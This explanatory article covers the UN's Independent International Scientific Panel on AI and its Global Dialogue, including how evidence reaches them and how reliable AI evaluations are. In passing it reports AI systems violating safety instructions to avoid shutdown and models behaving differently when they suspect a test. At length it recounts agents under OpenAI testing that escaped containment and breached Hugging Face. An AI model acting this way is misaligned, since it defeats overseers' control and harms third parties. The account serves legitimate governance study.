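# International AI governance forums that join policy deliberation with evidence submission

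## What the two tracks are and why AI forums try to join them

International forums on artificial intelligence (AI) bring governments together to discuss, and sometimes negotiate, what to do about a technology that a small number of companies develop. Several also gather evidence about what AI systems can do and how they behave. A forum's policy track is the part that deliberates, and its evidence track is the part that receives, produces, checks or summarises evidence. The two tracks are separate bodies at the United Nations. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a guide from a UN information centre, describes an Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) that assesses evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) where member states discuss policy.

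Forums add an evidence track because the companies that build AI systems hold most of the test results, incident records and logs (step-by-step records of what a system did) that would show a government how those systems behave. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers do not disclose much of what they know about a model's training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than the ones they release. An outside laboratory cannot resolve its doubts about a leading model by building a copy, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

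Governments are poorly placed to fill the gap themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its *Preliminary Report* that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that most depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. Much of the evidence available to a forum would therefore be self-reporting, which is evidence from the party whose conduct it concerns. UN News (2026) notes that companies already carry out many of the safety assessments of their own technology. Self-reported results can be accurate, but the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its discussion of how people might lose control of AI systems, warned that economic incentives may bias what companies collect about their own products. The alternative is independent measurement, where someone else gathers the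 evidence; government institutes sometimes run such tests jointly. Both kinds of evidence can reach a forum through evidence submission, which means handing over data or findings through a defined channel.

### Four things people call evidence

A forum has to decide what its submission channel is for, because "evidence" can mean at least four things, and each needs a different kind of checking.

Opinions and proposals are the easiest to recognise. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the Panel's preliminary report in July 2026, he told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. Governments may have good reasons to follow that advice, but nobody can check it by repeating an experiment.

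The document Guterres was launching is a synthesis assessment, a report that weighs existing research and produces no new data. The Panel's mandate is to be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, which means it informs decisions without recommending them. "Do not wait" therefore belongs in the speech, not in the report. Reviewers check a synthesis by asking whether it includes the right studies and weighs them fairly.

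Measurement data are results of tests or monitoring that others could in principle repeat. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five AI models from three companies on the same 139 questions and released the code and configuration files, so a skeptic with some money can rerun all the tests.

Finally, a behavioural finding is a documented observation of how an AI system acted, in a test or in ordinary use. The Panel gives a laboratory example in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Such a finding shows that the behaviour can happen, but not how often, and an outsider needs the log to judge whether the observer described the episode correctly. If someone repeats the same situation a few hundred times and counts how often the behaviour occurs, the result is measurement data.

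An experiment's findings may pass through a paper, a synthesis and a speech before they reach a minister, and the experimental conditions tend to get left out along the way. The Panel's executive summary covers the shutdown experiments in one sentence, with no model names or rates. Summaries normally omit such details, but in experiments on AI systems the conditions can determine the result.

### What an AI evaluation is

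An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system. The tester chooses a set of tasks, gives them to the model, records what it does and scores the results, often against an answer key. Some evaluations test capability (what the model can do) and others test propensity (how it tends to behave). The headline result is usually a single number, such as the share of tasks solved, which people then describe as a property of the model.

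Starace's experiment shows the problem with that. He used GAIA, a public test of general-purpose assistants whose 466 tasks require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. A model cannot browse the web on its own, so a program called a scaffold gives it the task, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Starace compared three scaffolds. In the first, the model alternates between planning and acting. In the second, it writes a complete plan before using any tools. The third divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress.

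On the harder of the two levels tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points. The 28-point gap leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces it to 14 points, so a delegate could be told either figure and have a correct account of the experiment. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two (for instance, a web browser instead of web search), so part of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organises the work.

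Changing the scaffold can change models' rankings as well as their scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared rankings of the same models on the same tasks when only the scaffold changed. Agreement between the rankings was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where the true value could lie anywhere from near zero to 0.58. However, Starace cites a large study of safety benchmarks which found that scaffolds made little difference to measured safety when the test format stayed the same.

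The model version matters because a company can change the model it offers under the same name. Starace used dated snapshots where he could, but Google's preview model had none, so anyone who repeats the test later may be testing a different model.

Results also depend on the prompts, the instructions the tester types in. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) ran every test condition under five wordings of the same instruction. Giving models tools raised accuracy where a program could answer the question, but for many pairs of models it also widened the spread in results caused by wording alone, which made the comparisons less reliable. Wording affects safety tests too. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have got past models' safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

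The number of runs matters because a model may answer the same question differently each time, and because test sets are often small. If a model gets about half of 86 questions right in one pass, and those questions are a sample of all the ones the tester might have asked, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 86), or about 5.4 percentage points. The 95% margin is then nearly 11 points either side. Starace ran each question three times. Repetition reduces the error from the model's own variability, but not the error from having only 86 questions.

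Another weakness of behavioural tests is that the model may recognise them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two set-ups for tasks that give a model an opportunity to sabotage research. With the institute's own set-up, models volunteered that the situation looked like an evaluation less often than they did with Petri, an existing auditing tool. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured rate of bad behaviour will differ between the two set-ups.

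A well-run test can miss problems that appear in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A forum that collects only test scores would have missed this change, so it has reason to collect incident records as well.

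*Evaluation Cards* (2026) says an evaluation report should include run logs, any changes the testers made during the test, failure patterns, differences between runs and access to the outputs. A forum should ask for this material because, without it, reviewers in the evidence track who receive two companies' scores cannot tell whether they are comparing two models or two scaffolds.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

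Decision-makers may ignore even sound data. Cash, Clark and colleagues asked why they use some expert advice and ignore the rest in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), and developed the answer in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They concluded that advice has to be credible, salient and legitimate. It is credible if the people receiving it think it meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. It is salient if it bears on a decision they face and arrives in time. It is legitimate if they regard the process behind it as fair, unbiased and attentive to their concerns. Advice that falls below some threshold on one of these qualities tends to fail, however well it does on the others.

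Different audiences can judge these qualities differently. In one of Cash and colleagues' illustrations, state officials trust a peer-reviewed survey of an aquifer because the state employs the best geologists, while local landowners distrust it because the geologists don't know the local ground. People who can't judge the science directly, which on AI must include most diplomats, rely on proxies such as who took part and whether interests seem to have steered the result.

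Strengthening one quality of research can weaken another, as happened in plant breeding. In conventional breeding, scientists were wary of involving farmers because they could not then standardise their field trials and feared for their credibility, so they kept the work in laboratories and greenhouses. The research stayed credible, but the crops did not suit local conditions and lacked the taste and storage qualities that farmers wanted. Farmers also did not see the process as legitimate, because nobody had consulted them. An international maize and wheat centre later began experimenting with ways to breed crops alongside farmers while maintaining scientific standards.

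An AI forum faces the same trade-off when it decides how closely to involve governments. Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that heavy government involvement can compromise scientific credibility, while complete isolation can leave the findings irrelevant to policymakers. Evidence from companies makes the trade-off harder. It is the newest and most detailed, which makes it salient, but companies also have the most to lose from it, which weakens its credibility and legitimacy.

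Cash and colleagues were not writing about AI, and in many of their cases public scientists could take their own measurements. Their nearest parallel is the cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador. Before the stocks collapsed, the official assessments used catch data from the offshore fleet, which maintained that the stock was healthy. There was no comparable way to include inshore fishermen's reports of falling catches, so the design of the channel determined whose evidence counted. Credibility, salience and legitimacy would not necessarily have exposed the error, because they describe how people perceive advice, and people can perceive all three in advice that is wrong.

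### The evidence dilemma

Salience depends partly on timing, which is especially difficult for AI because capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, which can become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to harm from AI. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". The Panel uses the same term but emphasizes the second risk, that the evidence will come too late to use.

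People who accept the dilemma still disagree about whether to act early or wait for more evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, grants that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. It defers some other risks until more is known. Deferral is easier to defend if capabilities grow fairly smoothly, and the paper argues that AI progress doesn't usually involve large discontinuous jumps as long as the inputs increase continuously. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the opposite concern from the international scientific report, that waiting could make the risk impossible to mitigate if sudden leaps occur.

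In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to requiring strong evidence before regulators act, because regulators would then systematically neglect the risks that are hard to study. They add that calls for "evidence-based policy" have served before to delay regulation and protect industry, over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 regulatory goals for doing so. This eases the dilemma, because a duty to report test results would probably do much less harm than a ban if the risk turned out to be small.

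A forum that joins the two tracks applies that idea between countries. Governments can ask for evidence before they have to decide, and those who gather it can learn which decisions are coming. The tobacco precedent suggests one risk, that a body always awaiting another assessment has a respectable reason to put off deciding. One safeguard is a trigger, a rule that obliges a body to act or respond when it receives a specified kind of evidence.

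## The UN Global Dialogue and its Scientific Panel on AI

The UN's two AI bodies originated in the September 2024 final report of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary expert group that Guterres convened in 2023. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the report recommended a scientific panel like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation. It also recommended a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's expertise and work towards a multilateral framework for AI. Member states committed to both bodies that same month in the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation, but left the details for later. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on those details, and the General Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 26 August 2025 as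 resolution 79/325.

### The resolution, clause by clause

The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has twelve numbered paragraphs on four pages. Its preamble limits the Dialogue and the Panel to the non-military domain. The Panel interprets this as excluding autonomous weapons, and also chemical and biological misuse of AI where it concerns the military. Misuse by private groups remains within the Panel's remit.

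Under paragraph 1, the Panel has 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their countries. Their task is to issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Panel can therefore report tests that others have run and published, but the Assembly did not ask it to run its own. The Assembly also gave it no power to obtain data from companies or governments, so the Panel may never learn of a worrying result that a developer keeps private.

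The Panel must submit one policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report to the Assembly each year. It can also publish thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", so it can write about recent events without asking permission. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel announced its first brief, on a breach of Hugging Face's systems by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating.

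The Panel may set up working groups and "consult informally with external experts" to obtain knowledge its members lack. An engineer from an AI company could brief a working group under that clause. Because these consultations are informal, the Panel does not have to issue a call for evidence, set a format for it or publish what it receives, and experts can decline to answer follow-up questions.

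The Panel's co-chairs also meet the Assembly up to twice a year, to give updates and "to hear views". At one such briefing, according to a UN transcript, the opening speaker encouraged delegates to raise doubts and concerns and asked the co-chairs to be as candid as possible. Delegates can criticise the Panel's work at these meetings, but the resolution gives them no power to amend that work.

Paragraphs 2 and 3 set the rules for membership. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so throughout their terms. The Assembly did not require anyone to publish these disclosures.

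The next four paragraphs create the Dialogue, an annual meeting of up to two days held alongside another UN event. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups can take part. The agenda covers seven themes, including safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in countries' capacity, human rights and open-source models. The Dialogue has to make time for the Panel to present its annual report, but no government has to respond to it. The meeting's two co-chairs write a summary.

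Paragraphs 10 and 11 cover funding. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates", so the two new bodies came with no new budget. It also encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, on condition that these are public. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reported that some experts were already worried about this arrangement because the money could come from technology firms.

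The General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, and may then decide whether the Dialogue and the Panel continue. The first Panel members' terms run until February 2029, so governments could end or rewrite the Panel's mandate before those terms expire.

### What governments argued about

The UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists consultations and drafts from January to July 2025. One of the hardest questions was how much say governments would have over the Panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted states to have a loose link to the Panel for giving administrative and governance guidance, and a larger role in nominating its experts. Countries of the Global North fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke took part in this dispute,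 but the successive drafts are consistent with the account.

Early drafts of the resolution proposed a much more complex structure. The zero draft of March 2025 had two tiers, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run the work, and the Assembly would elect a 40-member advisory committee to contribute to it. The next draft, rev1, replaced these with a single panel of 40. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, it also added a "Plenary on AI", where states would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give input. An appointment committee, half elected by the plenary and half chosen by the Secretary-General, would pick the Panel's members.

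The plenary and the committee were gone by rev2, on 4 June. Rev2 also omitted rev1's provision for the Dialogue's co-chairs to tell the Panel about relevant suggestions from participants. The outline that preceded the drafts, described in CADE's *Elements Paper for Scientific Panel on AI*, had let the Dialogue suggest areas for the Panel to assess. Under the final resolution, the Panel reports to the Dialogue, but nobody is responsible for passing anything from the Dialogue to the Panel.

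The co-facilitators described parts of rev2 as "bridging proposals" in the UN's *Letter from the Co-Facilitators* (2025). But Global Partners Digital, a group that promotes human rights online, called the draft a regression towards a state-centred appointment process in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). The article also reports that the G77 and China, the developing-country bloc, could not support the draft because the bloc wanted a process centred on member states and more help for developing countries in making their own AI policies. The main provisions then changed as follows.

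| | Rev2 (4 June) | Rev3 (24 June) | Rev4 (17 July) | Final text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations by states | "Due consideration", alongside other nominations | Same | No mention | "Due consideration", with no mention of other nominations |
| Limit on similar members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Disclosure of interests | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
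| Working groups and outside experts | No mention | Allowed, with experts consulted informally | Same | Same |
| Exchanges with the Assembly | One a year | Up to two | Up to two | Up to two |
| Political follow-up | A chapter in the Compact's review | A separate Assembly resolution | A negotiated declaration | Consultations to agree "common understandings" |

Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that the new draft tightened the rules on independence and gave the Panel more flexibility in its work. The draft also moved the Panel closer to governments by doubling the number of exchanges it could have with the General Assembly. The second revision had encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest. The third made disclosure compulsory but dropped those adjectives.

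Rev4 went furthest towards keeping states out of the selection. It dropped the reference to their nominations, but it also replaced the nationality limit with a limit on affiliation, which would have let one country supply many members as long as their affiliations differed. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* identified the proposed declaration as the main substantive change. The co-facilitators tried to reach agreement within a day. *Letter from the Co-Facilitators* (Chan Valverde, 2025) placed rev4 under a silence procedure until 1 p.m. on 18 July, under which a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects before the deadline. The text evidently did not survive in that form, because *AI governance cooperation* (2025) lists a fifth revision dated 1 August. The final version restored the consideration for states' nominations and replaced the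 negotiated declaration with something softer.

"Due consideration" is much weaker than a veto, and the plenary was never restored. The governments that wanted an arm's-length Panel got most of what they asked for, partly by leaving things out. Oweke writes that states could not agree on a fuller set of operating principles and settled for a vague resolution, so the Panel has to write its own rules of procedure.

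Company influence caused much less disagreement, because nearly all governments wanted to limit it. In April 2025, ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) called for safeguards against both corporate capture and state dominance. It also asked that panel members disclose their interests throughout their terms, which the final resolution requires. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) argued for a standing industry council of developers and deployers to inform the experts about new risks and trends, and a second council for civil society. The resolution includes neither council.

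The main objection to an industry council is that it would have given companies privileged access to the people assessing them, but everyone would have known about that access. Without a council, evidence from companies reaches the Panel through their publications, informal consultations or members who work for them. Oweke counts four of the Panel's 40 members whose main job is at a large US technology firm.

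### The appointment vote

The open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. In February 2026 the Secretary-General sent the Assembly a list of 19 women and 21 men, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not record a vote. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

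The US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", arguing that the UN should stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no power to regulate, so the objection holds only if its assessments are expected to lead to regulation later. That expectation is not unreasonable, since the advisory body wanted the policy dialogue to work towards a multilateral framework.

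The Panel kept both of its American members after the vote, but the vote suggests why it would be so hard to give the Panel the power to obtain data. By the Panel's figures, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, against 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. A rule requiring developers to hand over test results would probably need a lot of cooperation from Washington, which the Panel does not need to synthesize published research.

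Ukraine objected to one expert, Russia's nominee, citing the nominee's links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Members may serve in a personal capacity, but governments clearly still notice who nominated them. The United Kingdom voted in favour and urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

### 1,532 submissions

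While the Panel was being set up, the Dialogue was collecting written submissions. The UN's *FAQ* on the Dialogue reports that organisations and individuals in every regional group had sent 1,532 when the portal closed on 30 April 2026.

The UN has put the submissions online, but the total does not show how many contain measurement data and how many contain opinions or proposals. The invitation is a better guide to what they contain. The organisers asked for "perspectives" on AI governance. Contributors could identify priorities under the resolution's seven themes, flag emerging issues, and say what outcomes would make the first Dialogue a success. They could have submitted evaluation results, but the questions were better suited to proposals, and the organisers did not ask for the scaffold, prompts or run logs that a reviewer would need to check a result.

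A separate call invited governments and organisations to enter their initiatives in a "Partnerships Hub", which showcased more than 350 commitments, announcements and projects. The organisers reviewed these entries against eligibility criteria, but the FAQ describes no comparable check on the written submissions. Such a check may not have been necessary, because organisers can put a priority on an agenda without verifying it.

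According to the FAQ, the submissions informed the Dialogue's agenda and deliberations, but how they did so is harder to trace. At a Geneva event that the Global Network Initiative helped organise, participants complained that multilateral AI governance had not delivered the promised transparency about how such input shapes outcomes.

The Panel worked separately. According to its preliminary report, members prepared the document in the three months after their first meeting, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. This account does not mention the 1,532 submissions. Wider consultation with outside experts was to follow, starting from the preliminary report.

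Since then the Panel has promised more than the resolution requires. It plans "structured consultations", intends to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and has offered to take on new tasks that member states set. This voluntarily restores some of the feedback to the Panel that the negotiators removed. The Panel's *FAQ* tells stakeholders who want to engage that the Panel may consult experts informally and that further information will follow. Neither document sets out a channel for submitting evidence, with a form, a deadline or rules about what the Panel will publish.

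The resolution's basic division therefore remained in place through the first cycle. People outside government had an open way to influence what the Dialogue discussed, but no comparable way to submit evidence to the Panel's scientists. The planned consultations could provide one if the Panel gives them a defined form. They would not let the Panel obtain data that a company does not want to share, because the Panel cannot grant itself that power.

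### What carried over from the report to the summary

The Panel released its report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. It called the document "preliminary", although it had promised in its FAQ to deliver an inaugural annual report for that meeting. The label seems fair, since the Assembly had appointed the members only in February. The UN posted the executive summary in all six of its official languages, while the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page has the full text in English and French.

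The report notes that companies largely design the safety evaluations they undergo, and that, apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share. Assurance that a system is safe therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill". The report recommends judging a deployed system as a whole, including its tools and users, instead of the model alone. The Panel also lists questions it cannot yet answer with confidence, such as whether AI's productivity gains on individual tasks will add up across an economy, how much AI raises the risk of deliberately caused pandemics, and whether current governance instruments work.

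More than 3,000 people came to Geneva, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Panel had an hour on the first morning to present its report, followed by two hours of government statements.

The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary identifying four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The first is that AI holds great promise if its benefits are weighed against its risks and countries build capacity as well as access. The second is that divides in computing power, data and skills persist and require investment. The third is that human rights, and above all the protection of children, must be considered throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no single government,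 company or institution can govern AI alone, which makes the UN a distinctive place to convene the work.

Much of this matches the report. The Panel devotes a section to arguing that the AI divide is about the capacity to influence AI's development, not just access to it, and the co-chairs draw nearly the same contrast. The Panel's findings on unequal infrastructure, languages that AI serves badly and harm to children fit the second and third points. The Panel also describes governance as fragmented and calls for sustained dialogue between developers, states and scientists, which is close to the fourth point.

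This overlap is weak evidence that the report influenced anyone. Capacity gaps and human rights were already among the seven themes that states wrote into the resolution in 2025, and at the appointment vote China had urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Delegates who already had those priorities could have reached the same four points without reading the report.

The omissions are more informative. None of the four points mentions that AI capabilities are outpacing the ability to test them, or that AI models may recognise a test and behave differently. The points also leave out the information gap between developers and governments, the Panel's warnings about mass persuasion and the erosion of a shared reality, and the risk of losing control of AI agents, which the Panel calls "a governance step change".

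These subjects fell under one of the four thematic discussions, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Delegates may have discussed the Panel's findings there at length without agreeing on them, because the co-chairs were listing points of convergence. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* notes that the full document covers the main discussions as well. Ministries also had only five days to study a long technical report and settle their positions. Still, most of the findings in the four points were ones that governments could endorse without asking a company, or a country that hosts one, to change what it does.

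### Independent of whom?

On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report had not established that the Panel was independent. They stressed that they had no evidence of capture, but objected that outsiders had no way to check. Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the Panel.

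Panel members must disclose their interests, but the report includes no individual declarations, and the resolution does not require it to. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable public database of its experts' declarations, while the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. They want the Panel to publish itemised declarations and set up a committee with rules on when a member must step aside. The Panel's FAQ relies on the disclosure requirement and on members serving in a personal capacity. These safeguards may be enough to protect the Panel's integrity, but they do little for its credibility because the people who need reassuring cannot see the declarations.

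The Panel warns that developers assess their own products, but Tucker and colleagues also argue that the Panel's own claims about AI capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This criticism is partly unfair. The Panel's charts of AI progress draw on METR and Epoch AI, two research organisations that do not build frontier models, and the Panel can only synthesise existing research, much of which comes from companies. But it could have marked which findings rest on self-reporting and explained how it adjusted for that.

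They also argue that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms that existing systems already cause, in line with the research interests of some prominent members. The contents page doesn't really support this, since two of the eight headline findings are mainly about frontier capabilities and agents, while most of the others concern concentration, inequality, misinformation and rights. They have a stronger case when they ask how the Panel chose and ranked its topics, and what it does when members disagree. The report describes a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point, but it does not identify who dissented or on what. The United Kingdom had asked for those procedures in February.

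The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. The Panel's secretariat names them, as the resolution requires, but does not give amounts or conditions. No AI company is on the list, so Chatham House's fear has not come true in its simplest form. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to its headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties would not show that anyone altered a finding, but published declarations and itemised funding would let readers judge them for themselves.

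The Panel has better safeguards against government influence. Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether states can filter its reports as they do the IPCC's summaries, which governments approve line by line. The resolution contains no approval step. The Panel states that it had full discretion over the content, and its members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. States keep indirect influence through appointments, funding and scheduling. The Panel's offer to take on tasks from member states could add to that influence, depending on who defines the tasks.

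Oweke writes that governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, and were unwilling to place the secretariat in its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. They preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies, partly because those agencies compete with each other for mandates and money. The office ended up coordinating the secretariat anyway, with staff from other agencies. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the office and the secretariat because the office has its own policy agenda.

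The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". As a partial safeguard, the three people from the United Nations University who helped to edit and draft the report answered to the Panel on questions of content. The report gives no such assurance about the nine rapporteurs, who came from bodies including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. Some readers may also suspect UN influence where the report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks with developers and suggests that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help. Nothing indicates that UN staff added those lines, and scientists could easily hold both views. Publishing the drafting history would settle the question, and Tucker and colleagues ask for something close to that, including the release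 of any evidence submissions the Panel receives.

### May 2027 and the "common understandings"

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the Panel's next annual report is meant to inform it. Under paragraph 8 of the resolution, the Dialogue's co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea, must hold intergovernmental consultations "to agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Their predecessors did not have this task.

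The UN describes the 2026 points of convergence as the co-chairs' own observations, "not a negotiated outcome document", so a government that disliked a sentence could ignore it without consequence. Common understandings, by contrast, need governments to agree. A delegation can hold out over a word, trade one passage for another or refuse to accept the text. The agreed text will carry more weight because the delegations accepted it, but it won't be a treaty, and the resolution does not specify whether agreement has to be unanimous. The UN says in its FAQ that the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum", which is consistent with paragraph 8 only if the bargaining happens in the consultations and not in the two-day meeting.

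The co-chairs are to take into account the summaries of previous Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders, but paragraph 8 does not mention the Panel's reports. Delegates are free to read the reports and bring them up, and the Panel might count as a stakeholder, but the only route the text guarantees for the Panel's findings is through the co-chairs' summaries. If the summaries omit a finding about testing or AI agents, a government will have to reintroduce it.

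The common understandings then go to the review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session. The Assembly may also decide then whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, so governments could vote on the Panel's future within months of receiving its next report in May.

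## How evidence from the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident reached the United Nations

The Panel's first thematic brief deals with one behavioural finding. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps. Sixty-nine days after Hugging Face first reported the intrusion, ministers discussed frontier AI risk in the UN Security Council. The Panel had no power to demand the evidence, so it relied on what companies and investigators published.

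### Two companies with different records

On 16 July, about three days after the attack wound down, Hugging Face announced that it had found and contained an autonomous agent inside its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a forensic timeline of roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).

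Hugging Face had records of what the intruder did on its servers, while OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Hugging Face could therefore describe the damage but not explain the agents' behaviour. Its early account of the damage was also incomplete. Scientific American reported that the company knew of access to "several credentials" and some internal datasets, but was still investigating whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data.

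OpenAI had seen warning signs before July. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On 5 August, about ten weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had been collaborating. It confirmed its role in the attack five days after Hugging Face went public. IST points out that Hugging Face was an unusual target because it is an AI company that uses AI in its own defence, which may have made the attack easier to detect. A panel that relies on public disclosures will hear less about incidents that have no outside victim or whose victims never notice.

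The OECD's public incident monitor recorded the incident quickly. Its entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), is dated 25 July, nearly two months before the Panel's brief. An AI system wrote the summary from press coverage, and the entry appeared quickly because nobody had to examine the underlying records. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

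### METR's six days at OpenAI

Two staff members from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, were the first outsiders to examine OpenAI's records in depth. METR is a research organisation whose data the Panel had used in its preliminary report. The three agreed on terms with OpenAI on 29 July, spent six days on its premises over three visits, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

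For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR complained in a draft that this selection was incomplete. OpenAI then provided a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, in addition to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To test the new set, METR took 100 messages at random and looked in it for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board that week. This provided a check on OpenAI's selection, but METR could not search the company's systems itself and had to request each dataset.

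METR was free to reach its own conclusions, but only about an agreed set of seven questions. OpenAI set the dates in scope, from 26 June to 13 July, and asked for the question about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The terms excluded several questions that a government would probably want answered:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
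- how the behaviour arose in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate

OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges worrying that a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and says this affected its judgement calls about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot find out what those judgement calls were.

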